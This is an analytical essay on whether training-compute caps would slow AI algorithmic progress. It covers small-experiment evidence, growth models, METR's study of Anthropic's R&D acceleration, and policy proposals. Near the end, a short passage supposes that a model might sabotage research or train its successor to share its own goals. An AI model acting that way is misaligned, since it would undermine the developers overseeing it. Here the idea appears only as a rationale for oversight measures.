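If a cap had held all runs at 10^18 FLOP, developers could still have discovered the transformer, because it was already ahead at 10^16 FLOP, but they would have missed most of its eventual benefit. To judge what a cap holds back, it helps to ask separately whether researchers can find an idea with small runs, whether small runs can confirm that it works, and whether it helps a developer who can train only small models.

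### Finding ideas with small runs

Barnett estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it. He recorded the speed of the hardware separately. The total for the original transformer paper was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

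A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. Based on these results, Barnett doubts that caps alone would do much to slow algorithmic progress.

His totals overstate how strict a cap on single runs would be, because they add together all of a paper's runs. A paper that trained 100 models with 10^21 FLOP each counts as 10^23 FLOP in the catalogue. Even by this measure, the most expensive innovation took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, about a 26th of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Some techniques for spreading a training run across many chips need fast hardware but very few operations. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a hardware cap could have prevented that work even though a training-compute cap could not.

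The share of innovations that a limit would have allowed, one half on average, has also fallen over time. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If GPT-2's training compute was about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a limit at that level would have allowed 17 of the 22 innovations published before 2023, but only four of the 14 published since. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation with non-negligible compute will take 10^24 FLOP and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s.

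The catalogue includes only successes. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and most later tests at larger scale, so developing an innovation takes more compute than its entry shows. It also leaves out any idea that needs a larger run than anyone has yet tried. But the compute researchers used can overstate what they needed, because those with plenty of chips have little reason to economise. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that suit small models.

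Two exclusions are harder to correct for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough for Barnett to include their methods, and they may rely on larger experiments. He also leaves out post-training, which produced reasoning models. Post-training had used much less compute than pre-training, though he notes that this may change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

### Confirming ideas with small runs

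Small experiments can mislead researchers. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour larger models over more text was wrong partly because they had based it on small models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the Chinchilla paper's corrected advice makes little difference at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

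Reversals can happen over much smaller increases in scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million parameters, 24 was better.

Small runs may only need to weed out bad ideas. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) took changes that had helped or harmed a model with 1.2 billion parameters and tested them again at 3 billion. All seven changes that had helped the smaller model also helped the larger one, and the two harmful changes were harmful again. The ranking of the seven changed considerably, and the best at 3 billion had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion. With only seven changes and one run of each, that difference could be noise.

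More sensitive tests can also reveal what an ordinary small run misses. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) studied several differences between architectures that barely showed in a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. They became clear at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which takes about 60 times as much compute. Adding Canon layers, for example, saved about 30% of the training tokens at that size. But artificial tasks designed to test particular skills detected such differences with a hundredth to a thousandth of the compute per run.

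Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning for much of the unreliability. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and large ones less so. The team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings and looked for a scaling law. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they found none. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model.

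They then asked whether a transformer should normalise its signals (rescale them to a steady range) before or after each processing step, a question that had occupied the field for nearly three years. Training about 1,500 small models took as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters each. The results favoured normalising before each step, which is now standard practice, but one way of extending the curves put the other design ahead at sizes nobody had tested. Lourie and colleagues warn against relying on such long extrapolations. They also limit the method to changes in the model, because it relies on a link between loss and capability that breaks when the training data changes. That is a serious limitation if much recent progress has come from data.

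A cap on the compute used in a single run would not interfere with this. Each of the smallest models trains in under an hour on one chip, and the method's accuracy comes from the number of runs.

### Using ideas in small runs

An improvement may do little for a small model even if researchers can find and confirm it with little compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call improvements "compute-dependent" if most of their benefit comes at large scale and "compute-independent" if they help at every size. To test the distinction, they made changes to two versions of GPT-2, one with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million, and trained each model for 50,000 steps. A change scored 2 if it let the model reach the baseline's final loss in half the steps.

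| Change | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model answers | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
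| Sparse attention, which ignores some earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and nearly matched the baseline in the larger one. A researcher who tested them only at 50 million parameters would probably have dropped both. But the experiment never reached a size at which either clearly helped. The larger model's scores are also doubtful because they are below 1, even though both changes ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should give a score of at least 1.

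The combined benefit of the compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the changes may not be independent of compute. Because the experiment used only two model sizes and training stopped well before the models finished learning, it can't show whether the benefit would level off or disappear.

Sanderson and colleagues base their broader argument on published results, from which they estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. They estimate a factor of 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. They conclude that limits on hardware might slow the largest advances but would not stop progress, because the smaller improvements work at any scale.

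*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reaches a similar conclusion about where the gains came from. It reports a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for only 2.6. The first two, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The exact total is sensitive to the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. Changing that gap by 25% in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to about 36,000. The two changes still account for most of the total. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far less effort learning how to scale LSTMs. Two past changes are also a small sample for predicting the next one.

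Forethought used an earlier set of the paper's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have risen without larger runs. Between 2017 and 2025, as training runs grew, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, and almost all of that gain would have come from the transformer. Forethought thinks the paper may understate the effect of scale, because it assumes a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, while other studies found savings of seven- and 20-fold that grew with compute.

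Part of the apparently steady algorithmic progress may therefore have come from old ideas that became more effective as runs grew. A cap would stop that part. In the earlier example, where compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the frontier advanced at 41% of its former pace under a fixed cap. If efficiency grew only 1.9-fold a year once runs stopped growing, the frontier would advance at 24% of that former pace. A government trying to hold capability constant would then have to cut the cap by a little under half each year instead of two-thirds. These figures are rough because Forethought's estimate describes pre-training at a scale far below today's frontier.

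### Reasoning models under a GPT-2-sized cap

Reasoning models are the hardest case for the view that small runs are enough to find improvements. They brought one of the largest recent gains in capability, and neither Barnett nor Sanderson and colleagues cover the post-training that produced them. It is unclear whether anyone would have discovered them if every training run since 2019 had stayed at GPT-2's scale.

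The basic idea, reinforcing chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers, needs little compute. But the model learns only from its successes. If it solves a problem once in ten tries, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 tries, only about one in 1,600 batches of 64 attempts will include a success, which leaves training almost nothing to reinforce. A GPT-2-sized model might have succeeded often enough at simple arithmetic to show some effect, but that would have given researchers little reason to expect the procedure to work on difficult science questions.

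Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends on scale. It points to the need for some initial success and to studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones. It doesn't consider the evidence conclusive, and a clean experiment would be difficult. The main value of such training is probably how well it carries over to unfamiliar problems, which nobody has a clear way to measure. The outcome also depends on every earlier stage of training, so an experimenter would have to control many variables.

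Better methods could eventually have produced a strong enough base model without a larger run. GPT-3 used about 150 times GPT-2's compute, and GPT-4 about 10,000 times. If efficiency had tripled every year from 2019, a GPT-2-sized run would have matched GPT-3 in late 2023 and would match GPT-4 around mid-2027. At 1.9-fold a year, the dates would be around the end of 2026 and 2033. Both rates are probably too optimistic here, because the threefold rate comes from years when runs were growing, and the slower one consists mostly of the switch to transformers, which GPT-2 already used. It is also unclear how good a base model has to be to support a reasoning model. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in 2024, so a GPT-2-sized cap would probably have delayed the discovery of reasoning models by years, but might not have prevented it.

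Even if large training runs were needed to discover how to make models reason, they are not needed to use the method, because distillation can transfer reasoning ability to small models. A cap introduced now would be too late to keep the method from anyone.

### Caps near today's frontier and far below it

A cap near today's frontier, such as 10^26 FLOP, would do little to prevent discoveries. That is about 260 times the total compute used for the most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's catalogue. Developers could still test ideas at the largest size the cap allows, since each final run is such a test. They would miss methods that help only above the cap, but they couldn't benefit from those methods while the cap lasted.

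The evidence does support slower progress under a cap, because existing methods would no longer gain from larger training runs. The research restrictions in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty rest partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought concludes that if much of that fall depended on larger runs, a firm cap would remain effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

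The argument reverses if the cap rises, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a bad implementation might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100. Forethought therefore doubts that the plan in *AI 2040* would work. That policy scenario would slow algorithmic progress while letting the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Ending a cap suddenly would also add to the overhang, because any scale-dependent method that developers had found under the cap would save more compute as soon as they used it in a larger run.

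A cap would interfere with discovery itself only if it were very low. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is more than twice the total compute used for any innovation in the catalogue. If Barnett's projection is right, half of the innovations in 2028 that need substantial compute will take more than that limit in total, though their individual runs could be far smaller. A cap at GPT-2's level would conflict with most recent pre-training research as it was carried out. Researchers could adapt by splitting the work into smaller runs, tuning more carefully and using artificial tests, so the catalogue can't show how much they would lose. They would also already have the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and reasoning training, as well as large existing models to learn from.

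## How far algorithmic progress depends on the amount of research compute

A company under a training-compute cap can still buy more chips and run more experiments every year. How much this improves its methods depends on how strongly algorithmic progress responds to total research compute, and on whether researchers can make up for experiments the company can't run. Nobody has measured either well. The available evidence comes from economic models, an outside study of Anthropic and the record of Chinese developers with fewer chips.

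### A production function for algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from growth economics in which research effort produces new ideas and ideas become harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, as before. E here means the compute spent on experiments, not effective compute. The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace responds to experiments. With λ = 1, doubling E doubles the pace, and with λ = 0.5 it raises the pace by 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

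g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Each improvement raises A and so makes the next proportional gain harder, unless E rises too. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ × g_E, where g_E is the growth rate of experiment compute, and the bottom at β × g_A. Setting them equal gives:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If A grows faster than this rate, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and A's growth slows; if A grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. While compute grows as fast as it has in recent years, A's growth rate closes half of any gap from this rate within months. In the running example, where compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.68.

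A cap on single runs doesn't change any term in this equation, so A keeps growing at its old rate as long as research compute does. Moving the compute saved by a smaller final run into experiments raises A's level but not its long-run growth rate. In the earlier example, the 5.6% increase would eventually leave A about 4% higher than otherwise.

If E is instead held constant, the growth rate is proportional to 1/A^β, so it falls towards zero as A rises. The table starts from threefold growth a year and assumes β = 1 for illustration.

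| Years since research compute stopped growing | Yearly growth in A at that point | A, research compute constant | A, research compute still growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0× | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7× | 2.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.3× | 4.3 | 27 |
| 5 | 1.2× | 6.5 | 243 |

With β = 0.5, the difficulty of finding new ideas would grow more slowly, and A would reach 14 after five years. Under a run cap alone, the frontier would continue to advance at 41% of its former pace. If research compute also stopped growing, the frontier would start at that pace and then slow down.

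### Forecasts of a general compute slowdown

This model produces the forecast that AI systems will reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast assumes that growth in both training and experiment compute slows, whereas a training-compute cap would stop growth only in training compute.

The forecast delays are longer for harder milestones, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period after 2028. They are also longer in a version of the forecast with diminishing returns to training compute, where week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

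The evidence behind the forecast is weaker for research compute than for training compute. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models tested whether time horizon rises steadily with training compute. It did not test the forecasting model's assumption that more experiments produce better algorithms, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. Their data imply that efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold, so even the past rate is very uncertain.

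An appendix adds human researchers, L, to the production function by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α. The estimates for OpenAI are about 0.67 for α, which gives staff twice the weight of experiments, and about 0.95 for λ/β. OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. With these values, halving the growth of all compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That change is larger than it looks, because most of the 45% comes from smaller training runs. In this version, a given rise in training compute raises capability about three times as much as the same proportional rise in experiment compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, A grows about 2.2-fold. If experiment compute then stops growing while the company keeps hiring at the same rate, growth in A settles at about 1.35-fold a year. Methods would keep improving slowly for as long as the hiring continued, whereas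 in the version without staff, progress would fade away.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The intuitive case for a compute bottleneck is that researchers can't tell from theory which machine learning ideas will work, so they have to run experiments, which need compute. Better planning gets more out of each chip, but only up to a point. After that, extra researchers mostly wait for results.

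Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a more precise version of this argument. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. The argument uses a formula for how two inputs combine:

pace = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. If ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling however much labour a company adds. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes √(K × L), a Cobb-Douglas function, and the ceiling disappears. The last column of the table shows the effect of cutting compute while labour stays the same.

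| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling | Pace with a fifth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 | 0.39 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | None | 0.45 |

Forethought quotes Epoch AI's case for a strong compute bottleneck. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but noted that in other fields labour and capital are often hard to substitute for each other. One study of US manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, equivalent to ρ = −0.4. Epoch AI argued that at that value, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

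Forethought doubts that estimates of ρ from manufacturing apply to AI research. Manufacturing studies often observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by only about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. A laboratory with many researchers and few chips could stop failing experiments earlier or work on scaffolding, options that a factory doesn't really have. Forethought finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. That judgement rests partly on weak evidence, namely conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help.

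The two sides also disagree about what K should measure. Researchers use compute to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

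A training-compute cap would reverse that decline. The larger company in the earlier example has 9 × 10^26 FLOP a year for research under a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 1,800 experiments that each use 1% of the cap. If its research compute grows fivefold the next year, it can run 9,000, because the cap, and so the size of each experiment, hasn't changed. So if near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, a cap on run size would ease it.

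Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. It expects compute to become a serious limit eventually, though probably not in the early stages.

The dispute matters much less for modest cuts in compute, where the values in the last column of the table range only from 0.33 to 0.45. A published rule of thumb gives a similar result. With a fixed number of human researchers, a fivefold cut in research compute roughly halves the pace of algorithmic progress. The rule assumes that the pace varies with the square root of compute, so a fivefold cut slows progress by a factor of about 2.2 (5^0.5). An exponent of 0.43, inferred from a survey for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gives a factor of 2.0. At half the pace, efficiency that had been tripling every year would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

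### When AI models do the research

A company that loses four-fifths of its compute can no longer run most of its experiments, but it keeps its human researchers. If AI models do the research, the company also loses most of its researchers, because the models need compute to run.

The rule of thumb therefore predicts a larger slowdown, of about 3.5 times, once AI systems do all the research. A fivefold cut in compute leaves a fifth as many AI researchers working in parallel, each as fast and capable as before. Losing parallel workers reduces progress less than slowing every worker down by the same factor, so the rule uses an exponent of 0.25 for their number instead of the 0.5 it would use for their speed. Adding the 0.5 for experiments gives 5^0.75, or about 3.3. The prediction is rounded up to 3.5, partly because experiments would probably matter more when labour is abundant. Threefold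 annual growth would fall to about 1.4-fold.

The larger slowdown applies to algorithmic progress that automation may already have made much faster. If automation had made it four times as fast, a fivefold cut in compute would slow it to slightly above its pace under human researchers.

Better algorithms also get more research out of the same chips. Suppose that doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers of a given ability, as well as twice as many experiments. Research input then grows with A × E instead of E alone, and the growth equation becomes:

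g_A ∝ (A × E)^λ / A^β = E^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, growth still fades when E stays constant, but more slowly. If λ is larger, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates without new chips. The OpenAI estimate of λ/β is 0.95, just under the threshold of 1, but it is far too rough to show which case applies to AI research. Whitfill and colleagues assume the second case does not occur, so their forecasts would no longer hold if it did.

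### Acceleration at Anthropic

AI models already do enough research at Anthropic for outsiders to look for an effect on the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It measures progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. thezvi quotes the main findings, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the results of the alternative analyses.

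| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9× |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, better methods must account for it, and progress in methods must have sped up by more than total progress did. Suppose compute kept growing fivefold a year and efficiency had been growing threefold. For total progress to become 1.4 times as fast, efficiency growth would have to rise to about ninefold a year. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, it would have to rise to about 34-fold, and the frontier under a fixed compute cap would then advance about 30% faster than it did without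 a cap before the acceleration. This calculation counts every benchmark gain as an efficiency gain, including any from longer reasoning or from tuning models to the tests.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The contribution of research compute is harder to estimate. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold in a year, so its researchers probably had many more experiments to learn from as well as better assistants. METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times and is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted that analysis, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

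A calculation in an earlier note by METR (2026) makes a doubling in the rate of algorithmic progress plausible. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken half their time and the code is as good as before, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that their effective output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If labour has the two-thirds weight estimated for OpenAI and λ is 1, algorithmic progress would then be about twice as fast with unchanged compute.

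In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the benefit much higher, rating themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they really were 12 times as productive while progress only doubled, that would suggest that something other than staff time, such as experiments, was limiting progress. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain need not speed up the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

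Progress may also not have doubled at all. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae reports METR's own warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

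Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and credited it to reasoning models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic's jump earlier in the year might be a fluke, or the company might be catching up after lagging on the index. Later models make a fluke less likely. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the METR researchers' conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

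### Chinese developers with scarce compute

Export controls and a chip shortage have created something like an experiment in AI research with less compute. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by only about seven months on average. ChinaTalk would add two months to that gap because US companies keep their best models internal for longer.

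The production function predicts a stable lag between Chinese and US developers even if algorithmic progress depends strongly on research compute, so a stable lag doesn't show that compute matters little. If Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the compute and it grows at the same rate, their algorithms improve at the same rate too, from a lower level. In the version of the function that leaves out staff, a Chinese laboratory today is where a US laboratory was when it had a sixteenth of its present compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that was about 21 months ago. The real lag is much shorter, which is the evidence against a strong dependence on compute.

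Learning from US models could explain the difference. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese companies train on the outputs of US models, copy techniques that US companies have already shown to work, and buy datasets and practice environments after the price has fallen. Each replaces experiments they would otherwise have to run. Chinese companies have also developed their own innovations, especially in efficiency, but US companies can adopt those too.

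The Institute for Progress tried to separate the effect of compute from that of distillation. It used the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and estimated that distillation closes about half of that lead. The remainder is close to the observed lead of seven months. This match is limited confirmation, because the 13-month figure assumes an effect of compute that an experiment would need to test, and the distillation estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

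The comparison may become more informative now that access to US models is changing. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. Developers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes and tests code, and coding is where Chinese companies appear to have learned most from US models. If the lag grows while the ratio of compute stays the same, that would suggest access to US models had been making up for missing research compute.

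## Limits on development compute and other research inputs

A training-compute cap leaves a company free to buy more chips for experiments, delegate research to its newest AI models, and test any method it likes. Proposals published since late 2025 would restrict these activities. They target the sources of algorithmic progress more closely than a training-compute cap does, but they are harder to enforce. An inspector can check the cap by counting operations, whereas most of the proposed limits require judging what a chip or model is being used for.

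### A yearly cap on each company's development compute

felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on the total FLOP that a company may use for development in a year, covering final runs, experiments and failed runs alike. A progressive tax would apply below the cap, and a training-compute cap would limit each single run. A company could earn a larger allowance with an approved safety case, meaning a documented argument that it can manage faster progress safely. Safety research would then pay for itself partly in compute.

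The tax starts above an exempt amount, which spares small developers, and its rate rises with use. Suppose the cap is 100 units of compute a year. At invented rates, a company might pay no tax on its first 20 units, 25% of the cost of each unit from 20 to 60, and 100% from 60 to 100. A company using all 100 would pay tax equal to the market price of 50 units. Its last unit would cost twice the market price, so it would drop experiments that aren't worth that much. If a government set its rates too low, the hard cap would still limit each company's compute, because companies can't pay to exceed it.

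The training-compute cap is a backstop. First, it stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. Suppose the allowance is 10^27 FLOP and the company would normally use 10^26 for its final run. It could instead give up a year of experiments and train with ten times as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, better methods would take about two years to produce the same gain. A limit of 10^26 FLOP per run would prevent such a run. The cap also works immediately, whereas felipecalerof expects limits on research to have an effect only in the medium to long term. That delay makes sense, since next year's models will use methods that researchers have already found.

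The backstop is also meant to catch a large run that a company has recorded as something else. For example, a company that has used up its allowance might label further development as inference. A frontier run is difficult to disguise this way because it occupies tens of thousands of chips on one job for months, while a customer service handles many separate requests. But the backstop does not catch small experiments. A company could hide 10^26 FLOP of research, a tenth of its allowance, in a thousand jobs of 10^23 FLOP, each a thousandth of the limit on a single run.

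The yearly cap adds more to a run cap the faster new ideas become harder to find. The exponent β represents this rate in the growth model that Whitfill and colleagues use. If efficiency triples each year and only run size is fixed, effective compute rises 100-fold in 4.2 years. If research compute also stops growing, the same rise takes about 16 years with β = 0.5 and about 90 years with β = 1. The 16-year and 90-year figures are too long if AI models get better at research on the same chips, or if useful ideas come from outside the company. A limit on FLOP would also have barely affected the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took almost no compute.

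The limit restricts all research that uses the allowance, so safety experiments compete with capabilities work for the same compute unless the rule exempts them. A company under commercial pressure may cut the safety experiments first. The larger allowance for an approved safety case counters this only if the increase is big enough and the regulator can tell a good case from a bad one.

### Fixed shares for customers and safety research

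*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the *AI 2040* authors at AI Futures Project, proposes minimum shares of compute for other uses instead of a maximum amount for research. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes or for compute donations to safety non-profits. The remaining 5% at most would have to cover all work on making models more capable, including final runs, experiments and AI models working as researchers.

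The effect depends on how the company divided its compute before the limit. The table assumes a division loosely based on Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, when serving users took about a third of the total. The split between safety and capabilities is a guess.

| Use of compute | Assumed division before | Under the minimum shares |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 35 units | 70 units |
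| Safety research | 5 units | 25 units |
| Capabilities, including final runs | 60 units | 5 units |

Compute for capabilities falls to a twelfth, but the effective cut would be smaller because some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project models this spillover as another 5% of compute, which makes the cut sixfold. If algorithmic progress varies with the square root of research compute, a sixfold cut slows it by a factor of about 2.4, and efficiency that had been tripling every year would grow about 1.6-fold a year. If AI models do all the research, the exponent of 0.75 used earlier gives a slowdown of about 3.8 times and growth of 1.3-fold a year. The AI Futures Project assumed that the rule would start once AI could fully automate software engineering, so the second estimate is probably closer to its scenario.

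Final training runs would shrink too, since they come out of the same 5 units. If the company keeps its old proportions, its final run falls from about 6 units to half a unit. It could instead put all 5 units into one run, nearly as large as before, and do almost no research that year. felipecalerof's backstop would also be useful here.

The amount of compute allowed under a fixed share also grows with the company's total. If the total rises fivefold a year, 5% of it reaches the old 60 units after about 18 months. At 2.2-fold growth, OpenAI's rate in 2025, it takes just over three years. A fixed share therefore slows development only temporarily unless the government keeps lowering it, and the AI Futures Project suggests using capability measurements to decide when to do so. The group also acknowledges that a constant percentage adds most of the extra time while capabilities are still fairly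 low, and that it would prefer to have that time later.

Checking the customers' share of compute is harder than it sounds, because a company could get research done through its customers. An outside firm might use the company's model to generate training data and sell it back, and the company could also train on logs of what its customers asked. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither. This would have a drawback for the companies, because real use is an obvious source of information about where a model fails.

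The proposal requires a company to publish the results of research done with the safety share of its compute, along with the code, except for approved omissions such as details of the model's architecture. The regulator then doesn't have to separate safety research from capabilities research, which would be difficult because most projects mix the two and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. If the company uses this compute to find a better training method, it pays for all of the research and its competitors get the method for free.

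A company that has to publish its safety research may keep its best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, so the research would be about models unlike those it actually uses. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the publication rules were working. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further omissions from publication case by case, but the auditors would require them to publish any progress on capabilities.

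The simplest version sets the customers' share at 100%, which amounts to a pause. Any compute that customers didn't use would sit idle. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap, and notes that companies could stockpile training data beforehand and that human engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

### Keeping new models out of research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a government could limit the quality of that labour without restricting chips. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing a company to use a model in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

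The restriction is tighter when models improve faster. If the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 40% as long as the newest one can. If it doubles every two months, the figure is about 4%. The rule therefore has little effect if progress stays moderate, which might make it acceptable to people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, progress under this rule is faster than under minimum shares of compute at low levels of capability, and slower at high ones.

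It would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably have access to each model before the company could use it for research, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

Amodei made a similar but milder proposal in November 2026, as part of a framework for legislation. It would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it may lengthen the wait over time.

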